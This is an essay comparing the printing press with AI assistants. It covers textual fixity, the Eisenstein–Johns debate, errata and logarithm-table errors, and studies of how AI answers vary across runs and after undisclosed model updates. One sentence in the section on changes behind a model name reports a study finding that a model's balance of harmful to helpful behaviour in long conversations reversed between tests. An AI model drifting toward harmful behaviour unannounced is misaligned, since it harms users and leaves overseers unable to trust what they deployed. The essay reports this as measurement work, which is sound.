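# Lessons from the printing revolution for AI-mediated knowledge and epistemic authority

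## What the printing press and the AI assistant each do to knowledge

A printing press presses paper against inked type, so a workshop can set a text once and copy it many times. Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith from Mainz, developed the first European press for movable metal type around 1440, and by 1500 printers had worked in about 270 European cities. An AI assistant is a chat or agent product that answers questions in its own words. It is built on a large language model, a statistical model of text that a company has trained on an enormous body of writing. The best-known assistant is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022.

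Scholars, executives and politicians often compare AI assistants to the printing press, usually in terms of who can get knowledge, how accurate it is, and who holds epistemic authority. Epistemic authority is the standing that leads people to accept a claim because of who or what makes it. According to a familiar account, print moved some of that authority from the clergy to authors and their books. People now wonder how assistants will affect the authority of doctors, teachers and newspapers.

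### How a press made books

Before the printing press, scribes in Europe copied books by hand, one at a time. Each copy included any errors the scribe made, and another scribe could then copy from it.

Printing divided the making of a book into stages. An editor might first correct the "copy", the text to be reproduced, or compare it with other manuscripts. A compositor then arranged metal letters in lines and locked several pages of type into a frame called a forme. The pressmen printed a trial sheet, the proof, which someone checked against the copy, and the compositor corrected the type. To print the sheets, one man inked the type with leather pads, and another laid a damp sheet on it and pulled a bar that drove a screw down, pressing the paper against the type. They repeated this several hundred times with the same forme. The workshop then gathered the sheets into books and sold them.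 The books printed from one setting of type, called an edition, were nearly identical, though historians still dispute how close they were.

Type was costly, so the compositor reused the letters from each set of pages to set the next. The printer therefore had to decide how many copies to print before selling any, and he could misjudge demand. In Augsburg, the Zainer firm printed 36,000 books when the town had half that many people.

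That case comes from the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), which also estimates how much more printers produced than copyists. She wrote that a hard-working copyist finished two books in a little less than a year, while an early printed edition ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. At that rate, even an edition of 200 would have kept a hundred copyists busy for most of a year. By her estimate, ten copyists could supply one reader like the clerk in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, who longs for twenty books, while one printer before 1500 could supply twenty such readers. The figure for printers rests on an estimate that 268 printers in Venice produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, or about 370 volumes per printer per year. Eisenstein called the contrast very rough, and it probably overstates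 the press's advantage, since a Venetian printer was usually the head of a shop with several workers. But even with ten people to a shop, each would have produced about 37 volumes a year, compared with the copyist's two.

Printers in East Asia had movable type long before Gutenberg. Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in eleventh-century China, and the oldest surviving book printed with metal type is Korean and dates from 1377. In Europe, workshops in Mainz were selling printed Bibles and indulgences in the 1450s, printers were active in 110 places by 1480, and Western Europe's presses had produced more than 20 million copies by 1500. The wooden hand press became faster over the next three centuries but kept its basic design until Lord Stanhope built an iron one around 1800. *The Times* of London adopted steam presses in 1814. The machines spread quickly, but that is poor evidence of how quickly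 their wider effects arrived.

### How an assistant makes answers

An assistant also begins with other people's texts. The developer collects a large body of writing (web pages, books, computer code) and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. Given a stretch of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the values to make that token more likely. After many rounds, the values amount to a compressed record of the patterns in the text. The model can reproduce some often-repeated passages word for word, but it contains no collection of documents to search.

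After this stage, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training shifts it towards the kind of answer they preferred. Developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as code that runs or a proof that holds.

When someone types a question, the assistant passes it to the model along with the earlier conversation and the company's instructions, which the user does not normally see. Many assistants can also search the web and add passages from the pages they find. The model then assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the program draws one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because the draw involves chance, asking the same question again can produce different wording and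 sometimes different content.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, but the number of people is probably lower. As Daniel Walker explained in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI researchers and outside academics acknowledged in a 2025 study that their method counted log-ins and, for visitors who had not logged in, browser cookies. Someone who has two accounts or clears their cookies can therefore be counted twice. There is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people, but even a much lower count would be in the hundreds of millions.

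### One text for many readers, one model for many texts

A printing press gives many readers the same text, whereas an AI assistant writes a new text for each reader, so its readers have only the model in common. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi et al., 2025) describes the change as a shift from filtering to generation. Earlier systems selected among existing documents, while a language model composes a single answer to fit the context.

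If a medical handbook contains a wrong dose, every copy of that edition has the mistake on the same page, and a pharmacist who notices it can tell other readers where to look. When an AI assistant gives a wrong dose, the mistake appears in one conversation. The next person to ask may get the right figure, or the same wrong figure in different words, and neither person can look up the answer the other received.

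AI assistants also have no real counterpart to the proof stage. In a printing shop, somebody read the sheet before the public did, however carelessly. A company tests its model before release and may run automatic filters on its output, but the first person to read a given answer is normally the person who asked for it.

### Whether large models belong in the same family as print

Despite this large difference, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans class the two together in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They think it is a mistake to treat large models mainly as intelligent agents in the making. They see these models as a new way for people to use what others have already worked out, following writing, print and internet search. Elsewhere, Shalizi (2025)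 gives the criterion that a cultural technology changes how culture passes from mind to mind, as printing and sound recording did.

The "social" half of the label is less obvious. A market price reduces many facts about supply and demand to one number that buyers can act on, and a census category does something similar for a state, though both lose information. Farrell and colleagues hold that a model also produces a lossy summary, in this case of written culture, which people can manipulate, for instance by asking for an ornate argument in plain language. They also stress how much human labour models depend on, including that of tens of thousands of people who rate outputs. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

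The thesis gives a reason to expect some old worries about print to return, including homogenization, in which different people's texts, knowledge or beliefs become more similar. Models are most accurate about what was common in their training text and least accurate about what was rare. Farrell and colleagues think this pushes towards homogenization, but they leave the outcome open because designers could also build systems that draw out the variety in the training text.

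The main objection is that a technology for passing on knowledge should not be able to add to it. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's earlier paper *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* called the models "imitation engines", tested whether they could discover new tools and causal structures, and contrasted them with children. Since then, AI systems have settled questions that no text in their training data had answered. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) covers that result, new results in cryptanalysis, and an attempt by Anthropic's model Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers.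 It rates the models far below experienced mathematicians. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI.

One line of defence draws on *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, where Collas (2026) grants that machines now solve long-open problems but calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose product is human understanding. If he is right, people still have to come to understand an AI proof, and a cultural technology affects how they do so. The defence is limited, because an engineer who needs to know whether a statement is true can use the proof without anyone having understood it.

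The objection therefore defeats part of the thesis. Farrell and colleagues wrote that all existing systems were very far from the human capacity to find things out, and that making models larger would not change what they are. The first claim no longer holds, and the second looks much weaker than it did. Training on checkable results may be part of the reason, because it rewards a model for being right whether or not anybody has written the answer down. The objection does not affect their account of the channel between existing writing and the person who asks a question. A press never wrote its own text, so the history of print can teach a good deal about channels but nothing about a channel that is sometimes also the author. Proofs are also a special case because anyone competent can check one, regardless of where it came from. Most questions people ask assistants, such as what a symptom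 means or whether a news story is true, have answers that can't be checked this way, so the standing of the source matters a great deal.

### Structural and contingent consequences

Saying that AI assistants are "like print" doesn't specify how the two are alike. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), all at Google Research, argue that most such comparisons convey a sense of magnitude and little else. They warn that regulators who rely on these comparisons may apply an old remedy to a machine that works differently. They propose describing any technology by its site, its logic and its mechanism. The site is the human practice in which the technology intervenes, such as finding information. The logic is the principle by which it organizes what it handles there, and the mechanism is the physical or computational process that carries out that principle.

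The index at the back of a book and a library's card catalogue work differently, but both point readers to where knowledge is recorded. People also use a language model to find knowledge, but it infers a probable answer from patterns across its training text. Calling an AI assistant a new kind of index therefore correctly describes what people use it for, but not how it provides knowledge. A technology's effects also depend on where it is used. The telegraph sped up the news, and in commodity markets it gave rise to modern financial speculation.

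The description lets Qadri and colleagues separate a technology's structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from its contingent ones, which depend on institutions and on choices that remain open. In their example, the press's ability to produce thousands of identical texts was structural, while the split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it needed movements to translate religious texts into the languages people spoke and local princes willing to protect the reformers. Italy fits this account, since it had print shops in 77 cities and towns by 1500 and stayed Catholic. Contingent consequences can still be major. Printers distributed some 300,000 copies of Luther's works between 1518 and 1520, and it is hard to picture the Reformation spreading as it did without them.

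They add to their definition that a technology cannot operate without making its structural consequences possible. By that test, the Reformation would count as a structural consequence of printing, since presses helped make it possible. The stricter test is more useful because it asks whether the mechanism produces the effect regardless of the institutions around it.

That test is harder to run on assistants because no case comparable to Italy exists yet. Qadri and colleagues describe a structural loss of provenance, the traceable origin of a claim (who made it, where and when). A model blends patterns from its whole training text, so a sentence it produces cannot be traced to a particular document the way an index entry can be traced to a page. They think web search only partly restores provenance, because the reader still sees the model's rewording first. They see a similar break in authority.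 A signed encyclopedia entry gives readers someone to challenge, whereas a model produces a claim because it is a probable pattern in the data.

The loss may not be wholly structural. Farrell and Shalizi write in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that, with the right access to a model and its training text, one can trace an output back to individual sources and their authors. If so, some of the loss comes from companies choosing to keep both closed. But such tracing only estimates how strongly particular texts influenced an output, which is much less informative than a footnote, so part of the loss is probably structural. Qadri and colleagues themselves say that the line between structural loss and loss by choice is open to argument.

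For these reasons, the following sections compare the press and the AI assistant one mechanism at a time, starting with the stability of texts. Even the example of the press needs care here, because historians of the book have good grounds for doubting that it produced the "perfectly identical texts" that Qadri and colleagues credit it with.

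## How stable printed texts were and how stable AI answers are

Historians of the printing revolution disagree mostly about fixity, which means that a text stays the same across copies and over time, so that readers can cite and correct it. Eisenstein made fixity central to the subject, first in her 1968 article and then in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Since the 1990s, other historians have argued that early printed books were less stable than she thought, and that their reliability came more from people than from presses. The dispute matters for AI assistants too, because their answers can change from one minute to the next.

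### Eisenstein's case for fixity

Eisenstein began with the period before print, when readers wore out manuscripts and copyists added new errors whenever they replaced one. Damp, vermin or fire could destroy even the manuscripts nobody used. In 1417 the Italian book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of *De rerum natura*, a poem on nature by the Roman writer Lucretius. Someone copied it before it disappeared, but Eisenstein thought the poem's future uncertain until a printer issued an edition in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600.

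Eisenstein argued that readers in different cities could own the same edition, so one could direct another to a particular page. A reader who found a mistake could say exactly where it was, and the printer could issue a correction that applied to every copy. Printers gathered these corrections into errata, printed lists of the mistakes found in a book. Eisenstein pointed out that Erasmus could issue errata in the sixteenth century but Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin around 400, could not, because each copy in his day had its own mistakes.

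Once print preserved a corrected text, the next scholar could start from it. Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy in 1543, and by 1551 Erasmus Reinhold had used it to calculate a complete new set of astronomical tables, which came into wide use. Eisenstein noticed the same pattern in maps, chronologies and bibliographies, where sixteenth-century scholars first reproduced the work of ancient Alexandria and soon surpassed it. She thought the fixity of print helped to explain why these gains lasted when earlier revivals of learning had faded.

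She conceded that early printers may not have been able to produce standard editions in the modern sense, and that differences between copies did multiply. But she was comparing print with manuscript, and her argument depends only on copies being alike enough for a correction to one to fit the others.

### Pirates and pressmen

Adrian Johns, a historian at the University of Chicago, thought even that gave printing too much credit. His *The Nature of the Book* (1998) describes how unauthorized printers in early modern London copied and altered books so often that a buyer could not assume a copy contained what its author had written. Scientific books had the same problem. Unauthorized publishers quickly made poor copies of Galileo's drawings of the moon, and for the rest of the century readers had trouble finding a reliable edition. Newton's *Principia* fared better because its printer was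 closely supervised.

Johns concluded that "it is not printing per se that possesses preservative power" (quoted in Williams, 2004, *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*). In his view, the power comes from how people use printing, so historians have to explain why fixity failed in some cases and held in others.

One of his examples, according to History News Network, is a pirated *Hamlet*. In the play's first printed edition, from 1603, the prince says "To be, or not to be, I, there's the point" ("I" was a common spelling of "aye"). According to Internet Shakespeare Editions, the speech also comes much earlier than in the 1604 edition, Polonius is named Corambis, and the Queen denies any knowledge of her husband's murder and promises to help avenge it. The 1603 text is only about half as long. Piracy is one of several explanations for it. According to LEMDO's *Hamlet*,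 scholars still disagree about how it came into being.

The example is weaker evidence against Eisenstein than it looks. The 1603 edition was a bad text, but print had fixed it, so buyers all got much the same version, and scholars can now compare it line by line with the 1604 edition. Johns has good grounds for saying that print gave a buyer in 1603 no way to tell which *Hamlet* to trust. Readers had to judge a book by what they knew of the people who made and sold it.

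In *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order, 1450–1830* (2003), the historical bibliographer David McKitterick raises an objection to Eisenstein that is more damaging because it applies to honest printers too. As West (2004) explains in a review of the book, type was too costly to leave idle, so workshops read proofs in a hurry and often went on correcting after printing had begun. They kept the sheets they had already printed, and nobody tracked the order of printing when the sheets were gathered for binding, so a single copy could mix earlier and later versions of different pages. If a workshop corrected ten sheets of a book during the run, there were 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of copies in most early editions. Printers also cut an author's text when they had miscalculated the space.

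Readers seem not to have minded the variation much. They were used to manuscripts, which always varied, and authors' prefaces invited them to correct the text themselves. Few appear to have copied all the listed corrections into their books. The book historian Sarah Werner describes a copy of a book by the seventeenth-century poet Richard Flecknoe in which somebody did follow the errata list. That copy also has two pages numbered 79, because a leaf the publisher meant to replace was bound in next to its replacement.

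West dates the dependable stability of modern books to about the last 150 years. One cause was stereotyping, in which printers cast a metal plate from a page of type and could then reprint the page without resetting the type and adding new errors. McKitterick thinks the first buyers of printed books valued speed and quantity, and saw print as a way to preserve a text by making many copies. He describes the early changes as gradual, and West takes him to mean that there was no printing revolution before 1830.

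### What each side can keep

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* published an exchange between Eisenstein and Johns. Eisenstein complained that Johns treated the move from script to print as inconsequential. She also objected, as Williams recounts, that he treated two events four centuries apart as one: the opening of print shops across Europe and the industrialization of printing. Johns answered that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history and that he meant to supplement her book, though he thought its shortcomings were hard to repair from within.

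Eisenstein and Johns were closer than their tone suggests. Eisenstein is right that print was more stable than manuscript. Stop-press correction produced a few versions of a page, whereas a hundred copyists could produce a hundred, and an errata list is only worth printing if most copies contain the same mistakes. Her point about survival also holds, because survival depends on the number of copies and doesn't require them to be perfect. But any suggestion that the press alone made texts reliable is wrong. Johns is right that people had to work for reliability, through supervision, reputation and trade rules, but piracy does not show that print was as unstable as manuscript.

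Johns (2006), reviewing McKitterick, wrote that features such as standardization were cultural achievements in which the press was only one factor. He added that the revisionists still had no synthesis to rival Eisenstein's, so many historians fell back on intuitive ideas about print.

The literary historian Peter Stallybrass defends the printing revolution on other grounds. He thinks both sides have paid too much attention to books. Printers print sheets of paper, and in 1907, when Britain first took a census of production, books made up only 14% of the value of the country's printing. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, certificates in which the Church granted remission of sins, with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. In 1499–1500 one printer produced 142,950 of them for the monastery of Montserrat. By 1515 the English crown was using similar forms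 to collect a tax. Stallybrass thinks the most radical effect of printing was that it made people write by hand, since a blank form is useless until somebody fills it in. Stop-press corrections do little to weaken this argument, because a form needs only a short text repeated many thousands of times.

### Why the same question gets different answers

An AI assistant's answers vary for reasons that mostly have no parallel in a print shop. The assistant chooses each token partly at random, and its answers also depend on the wording of the question, the company's hidden instructions, any stored information about the user and, if it searches the web, the pages the search returns.

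The system itself changes over time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use that term for undisclosed changes that materially affect what users see. A company may retrain the model, or keep the same model and change its instructions, filters, search tool or the rules that send each question to one of several models. Companies also withdraw old models, and people outside the company can then no longer question a withdrawn model unless the company has released its files.

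Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, measured how much answers vary when an assistant gets the same question repeatedly. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list, such as a list of board games. They asked each assistant each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 answers. Two answers from the same assistant to the same question had different first items 32% of the time. On average, about 60% of the items that appeared in either list appeared in both.

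Answers differed even more between assistants. When the researchers asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity gave the same three sports in every run, none of them Kambala. So even an answer that stays the same across runs can depend on which assistant someone uses.

These figures come from anonymous users in a single week, and they measure agreement, not accuracy. For example, a list of good board games can change without becoming wrong. Answers were noticeably more stable for questions with objective answers than for questions of taste.

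Studies that compare the meaning of answers have found much more consistency. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, taken from public online discussions. The researchers asked each one 30 times in its original form and in five rewordings, then used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. Both models were highly consistent, though the wording of the question made some difference. Such scores can miss important differences, since two answers can be close in meaning overall and still differ on a number the reader needs.

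*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to detecting contradictions. It put 270 security and privacy questions to five models ten times each and checked whether the ten answers supported one another. They did for 90% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model. One exception was a question about whether HTTPS, which encrypts a web connection, makes a site safe. In one run Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees encryption and validates the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or more for quality, so a reader who saw either would have had little reason to doubt it.

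Chatbots' political judgments were also fairly steady. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had five chatbots score 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day for 30 days. An action's two scores from the same day fell on opposite sides of the scale less than 1% of the time for the Claude models and almost 4% of the time for Gemini.

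The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they define sameness differently. Two people who ask an AI a factual question about health will usually get much the same advice, but they may well get different recommendations if they ask for the best of something.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that, on a test of social bias called BBQ, the chat versions of the models gave inconsistent answers 14.7% of the time with web search off and 21.2% with it on. The margins of error overlap, so the effect may be smaller than that, but these figures show no sign that tying answers to documents through search made them more stable.

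### Changes behind the same name

Changes over time are harder for users to notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect them. The researchers asked each model for a single token and recorded the probabilities behind it, because a lasting shift in those probabilities means that something has changed. They ran this test every hour for more than four months on 189 services from ten providers, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. At one provider, Fireworks, a service changed about twice a year on average. The test can detect changes that no user would notice, so it is a poor measure of how much the answers changed.

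AI answers sometimes change a lot while the model name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A printed book usually carries some evidence of which version it is. The 1603 *Hamlet*, for example, has its publishers' names and the year on the title page, so a reader can tell it from the 1604 edition. Abraham and Bucknall looked for similar evidence at nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All nine offer dated version names to programmers, but only two publish a list showing which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" stands for. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model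 behind it more than once. None of the companies publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one its safety documents describe.

Much of this instability is avoidable. A company can keep a dated version available, and programmers can often switch off most of the randomness. When a developer releases a model's files, anyone can store a copy and run it years later. Abraham and Bucknall warn that removing the randomness does not help if the company then replaces the model. As with early print, the stability of the text depends a good deal on what people decide to keep fixed. Without such effort, though, a printer still produced several hundred similar copies, whereas an AI company produces millions of separate conversations.

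### What a correction needs

An erratum works if readers can find the faulty passage, the corrector knows which copies contain it, and the correction can reach the owners of those copies. Early printers met the first condition well and the second roughly, since stop-press changes meant that some copies never had the mistake. They did worse on the third. They could print a list of errata in the book or send out a slip, but many readers never wrote the corrections in. Still, anyone who opens such a book today can usually find both the error and its correction.

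When an assistant gives a wrong dose, the user can save the answer or send it to a pharmacist. But a pharmacist who asks again and gets the right dose can't tell whether the mistake was rare or common without asking many more times. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues calculated that eight runs almost always identify the item an assistant most often puts first, if that item has a clear lead. If two items are close, eight runs identify the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs about three times in five.

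The second condition fails almost completely for outsiders. AI answers have no editions, and the closest equivalent is the set of all answers that a particular version of the system has given to similar questions. Only the company might be able to search that set, and only as far as it has kept the records. Even then, a search for one phrase would miss answers that gave the same wrong dose in other words.

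AI companies are in principle better placed than printers to reach readers, because they can write to anyone who has an account. They can't reach people who used the assistant without logging in or who read an answer that a user had pasted elsewhere. They can easily change the system, which corrects the answer for everyone who asks afterwards, whereas a corrected second edition of a book left the first one on people's shelves. But the change doesn't help someone who has already read the wrong dose, and if the company doesn't announce it, nobody learns that there was a mistake, while readers of a printed erratum at least learn that the book was wrong.

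### Whether citations restore what is lost

Correction is even harder if nobody knows where a claim came from. The loss of provenance that Qadri and colleagues describe deprives readers of context that would help them weigh a claim. An AI answer can present a statement from a peer-reviewed article and one from an internet forum in the same style. Disagreement is also hidden, because each user sees only one version of an answer that may differ from one run to the next.

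They argue that adding citations does not solve this, because the model has already mixed together the sources behind its text. They suggest limiting some systems to retrieved material, or using the model only to query and summarize a fixed database that people can audit.

A reader can check a dose in an AI answer without knowing how the model produced it. A citation that links to a reliable page is enough, much as a footnote would be, provided the page really supports the answer. The link also restores part of what made errata possible, because the page has an address and often a named author who can correct it.

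How much stability citations restore depends on how closely an answer follows its sources, and the repeated runs give some idea of that. On a scale where 1 means that two lists agree completely, pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question averaged 0.73. The average rose to 0.82, still short of complete agreement, when both answers had used the same search query and cited the same websites. If an author corrects a mistake on a cited page, later answers may not pick up the correction, and the author has no way of finding the earlier answers that repeated the mistake.

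## How errors spread through printed books

The uniformity that made errata lists possible also meant that one printing mistake could reach every buyer. In 1631 the royal printers Robert Barker and Martin Lucas left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment and printed a thousand Bibles that read "Thou shalt commit adultery". Collectors call the book the Wicked Bible. According to the auction house Bonhams, in *Bible in English, Authorized Version*, the mistake came to light about a year later. King Charles I summoned the two men to the court of Star Chamber, which fined them £300 and took away their licence, and officials burned most of the copies. Sotheby's quotes an account from 1668 in which a church court, the High Commission, dealt with the printers instead, but the number of copies and their destruction are the same.

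### One mistake in every copy

Hand copying and printing spread mistakes differently. Suppose a thousand scribes each copy the same correct manuscript, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping a particular word. On average, one copy will lack the word. Now suppose a compositor has the same chance of dropping the word and sets the page once for a thousand printed copies. Usually every copy will have the word, but one time in a thousand none of them will. The average number of faulty copies is one in both cases, but a reader who compares a faulty manuscript with another copy will almost certainly see the mistake, while a reader who compares two books from a faulty edition will find no difference between them.

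The contrast was less sharp in practice, because scribes copied earlier scribes' mistakes and printers corrected type during a run. Eisenstein still thought it mattered. She wrote that fourteenth-century copyists, however closely supervised, could not have committed a "standardized" error like the one in the Wicked Bible. She also saw a benefit, since one scholar's correction could reach a great many copies, just as one compositor's error could.

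The error in the Wicked Bible was easy to catch because readers knew the commandment by heart and had other Bibles to check. Mathematical tables are a harder test of whether corrections spread as well as errors, because readers don't know values such as the logarithm of 57,628 by heart.

### Six errors in twenty tables

The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, which let anyone with a printed table replace a long multiplication with an addition. Navigators, astronomers and surveyors relied on such tables, but few people had the patience to calculate one. The English mathematician Henry Briggs published part of a table in 1624. In 1628 Adriaan Vlacq, in the Netherlands, published a table covering every number from 1 to 100,000 to ten decimal places.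 According to *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987), every table published for the best part of 300 years derived, directly or indirectly, from those two.

In the 1820s the survey of Ireland needed accurate logarithm tables, and the English mathematician Charles Babbage compared existing ones to produce a better one. He repeatedly found the same six errors, which he reported in 1827 in *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*. *The Calculating Engine*, published in the *Edinburgh Review* in July 1834, gave a fuller account. Project Gutenberg lists Babbage as its author, but the science writer Dionysius Lardner wrote it. Lardner wanted the public to support the machine that Babbage was building to calculate and print tables, so he had a motive to make the existing ones look bad. He was right about the six errors, however, and Roegel's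 *Introduction to Chinese and Japanese tables of logarithms* (2012) lists them beside the correct values.

Lardner counted thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 that had the same six errors. Two sets from Paris and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence had them too. Babbage found the six errors in a twentieth set, a Chinese one that belonged to the Royal Society in London, though nothing in it showed that anyone had copied it from another work. He called the conclusion that the Chinese tables came from Vlacq's "irresistible". These were common-source errors, mistakes that many texts share because they derive from the same origin.

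Babbage could have learned where the Chinese tables came from without comparing any digits. The Chinese book did not give its source, but Roegel points out that the mathematician Georg Vega had already written in a European book in 1794 that printers in Beijing had reissued Vlacq's tables early in the eighteenth century.

Two of the six errors, in the logarithms of 57,628 and 57,629, came from printing rather than calculation. The two entries stand one above the other in the table, and Lardner thought the compositor had set both correctly. During printing, a 4 and an 8 came loose and stuck to the pads used for inking, and the pressmen put them back in each other's places. The swap was in the eighth decimal place, but it also caused errors in seven-place tables, because an editor shortening a logarithm to seven places drops the last three digits and adds 1 to the seventh if the eighth is 5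 or more.

| Number | Correct logarithm | Vlacq's table | Correct to seven places | Shortened from Vlacq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,628 | 4.7606335475 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335 | 4.7606336 |
| 57,629 | 4.7606410836 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606411 | 4.7606410 |

Lardner found the resulting errors in sixteen sets of seven-place tables. The swapped digits do not appear in these tables, so a user could not have guessed what had gone wrong. Lardner also suspected that some copies of the 1628 edition were correct because the pressmen had printed them before the type came loose, but he had no way to collect the copies and check. If he was right, copies of the edition varied in the way McKitterick described, and later editors happened to work from faulty ones.

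Vega's table of 1794 was not a separate piece of work, though it looked like one because Lardner named it among the few without the six errors. In 1874 the Scottish mathematician Edward Sang compared part of Vlacq's table with logarithms he had calculated himself to fifteen places. In *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms*, he reported 42 errors among the 10,000 numbers from 20,000 to 30,000. Forty were errors of a single unit in the tenth decimal place, and two were misprints. Vega's table repeated all but one of the 42. He had corrected the six errors that Babbage later listed but kept dozens that nobody had yet noticed.

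Even Babbage's table had one of Vlacq's misprints. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, a letter of 1872, Sang thanked a reader in Milwaukee for spotting a wrong last digit in the logarithm of 52,943. He traced it to Vlacq, whose printer had again put an 8 instead of a 4, and found it in well-known tables by Taylor, Callet and Hutton as well as Babbage's. Babbage had his proofs read nine times against older tables, but these included Taylor's, Callet's and Hutton's, so three of his checks confirmed this error.

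### How far a correction travelled

Lardner's article also describes an error that somebody did find and correct, in the *Opus Palatinum*, a huge collection of trigonometric tables published in 1596. The German mathematician Georg Joachim Rheticus began it, and his pupil Valentinus Otho finished it after Rheticus died. The cotangents and cosecants of very small angles were badly wrong. The cosecant of an angle is 1 divided by its sine, which is tiny when the angle is tiny. Rounded to ten decimal places, the sine of ten seconds of arc (a 360th of a degree) is 0.0000484814. Dividing 1 by that gives 20,626.467, close to the figure in the book, but the true value is 20,626.481. The sine increases with the angle, so the error shrank from page to page and disappeared on the 86th.

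*A reconstruction of the tables of Pitiscus' Thesaurus mathematicus (1613)* (Roegel, 2011) reports that the Flemish mathematician Adrianus Romanus noticed a fault in trigonometric tables printed in 1596. He didn't need a second table to find it, because the figures broke a rule that connects three trigonometric values. The theologian Bartholomäus Pitiscus then recalculated 86 pages, and a corrected edition came out in 1607. Lardner puts the delay at thirteen years, but the dates he gives, 1596 and 1607, are eleven years apart, and Roegel gives the same dates.

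By then most buyers already had the faulty version, so the new pages could go only into the remaining copies. Corrected copies are very rare. In 1778, 171 years after the correction, a Berlin table-maker named Schulze reprinted the whole faulty section because the Berlin Academy's library had an uncorrected copy. Corrected copies are recognizable by their poorer paper and worn type. They also have a new mistake at the foot of page 7, where the printer swapped two words.

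Eisenstein was right that the press could spread a correction as far as an error, but corrections often did not travel that far because they had to reach people who already owned the book.

Even a correction that reached its readers could contain a mistake. In 1792 a London printer issued large logarithmic tables by Michael Taylor. A French mathematician who had been calculating a similar work gave up the idea of publishing it when he learned of Taylor's, and Babbage later bought the manuscript. Taylor and the Frenchman had not known of each other's calculations, so differences between the two works were a good guide to errors. A comparison showed nineteen in Taylor's. In eighteen of them, Taylor's calculators had either forgotten to carry a 1 to the next column or carried one where it did not belong. The other came from a 9 that somebody had put in upside down, making a 6.

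Mistakes could also spread within a table before it reached the printer. A forgotten 1 in the sine of 25°5′4″ caused errors in the next five entries, because the person calculating the table worked out each entry from the one before.

The *Nautical Almanac*, the British government's yearly handbook for navigators, printed the nineteen corrections in its volume for 1832. One was for the cosine of 14°18′3″, but the list gave the angle as 4°18′3″. The volume for 1833 changed it to 14°18′2″, which was also wrong. Lardner observed that the 1836 volume would need an "erratum of the erratum of the errata". The harm was probably small, because a reader who turned to either wrong angle would have seen that the digits there did not match the ones he was supposed to replace, though he would not have found the real error.

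Other official tables were much worse. The Board of Longitude, which the British government had set up to improve navigation, published a volume of tables for use with the *Almanac*, and one person found more than a thousand errors in its first edition. Another of the Board's works, which corrected measurements of the moon's distance from certain stars, had seven large pages of errata listing more than 1,100 errors. That list itself contained mistakes and needed further errata. Lardner also picked forty tables at random from a private collection and found that their errata listed more than 3,700 errors in total.

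These totals count only the errors people found, and they can't be converted to an error rate because Lardner doesn't say how many figures the tables contained. Sang's comparison does give a rate for Vlacq: 42 wrong in 10,000, or about 0.4%.

### When separate calculators made the same mistake

The comparison with the French manuscript worked because the two calculations were done separately. Organizers of large tables tried to get the same advantage by giving each sum to two or more people (then called "computers") and accepting a result only if their answers matched.

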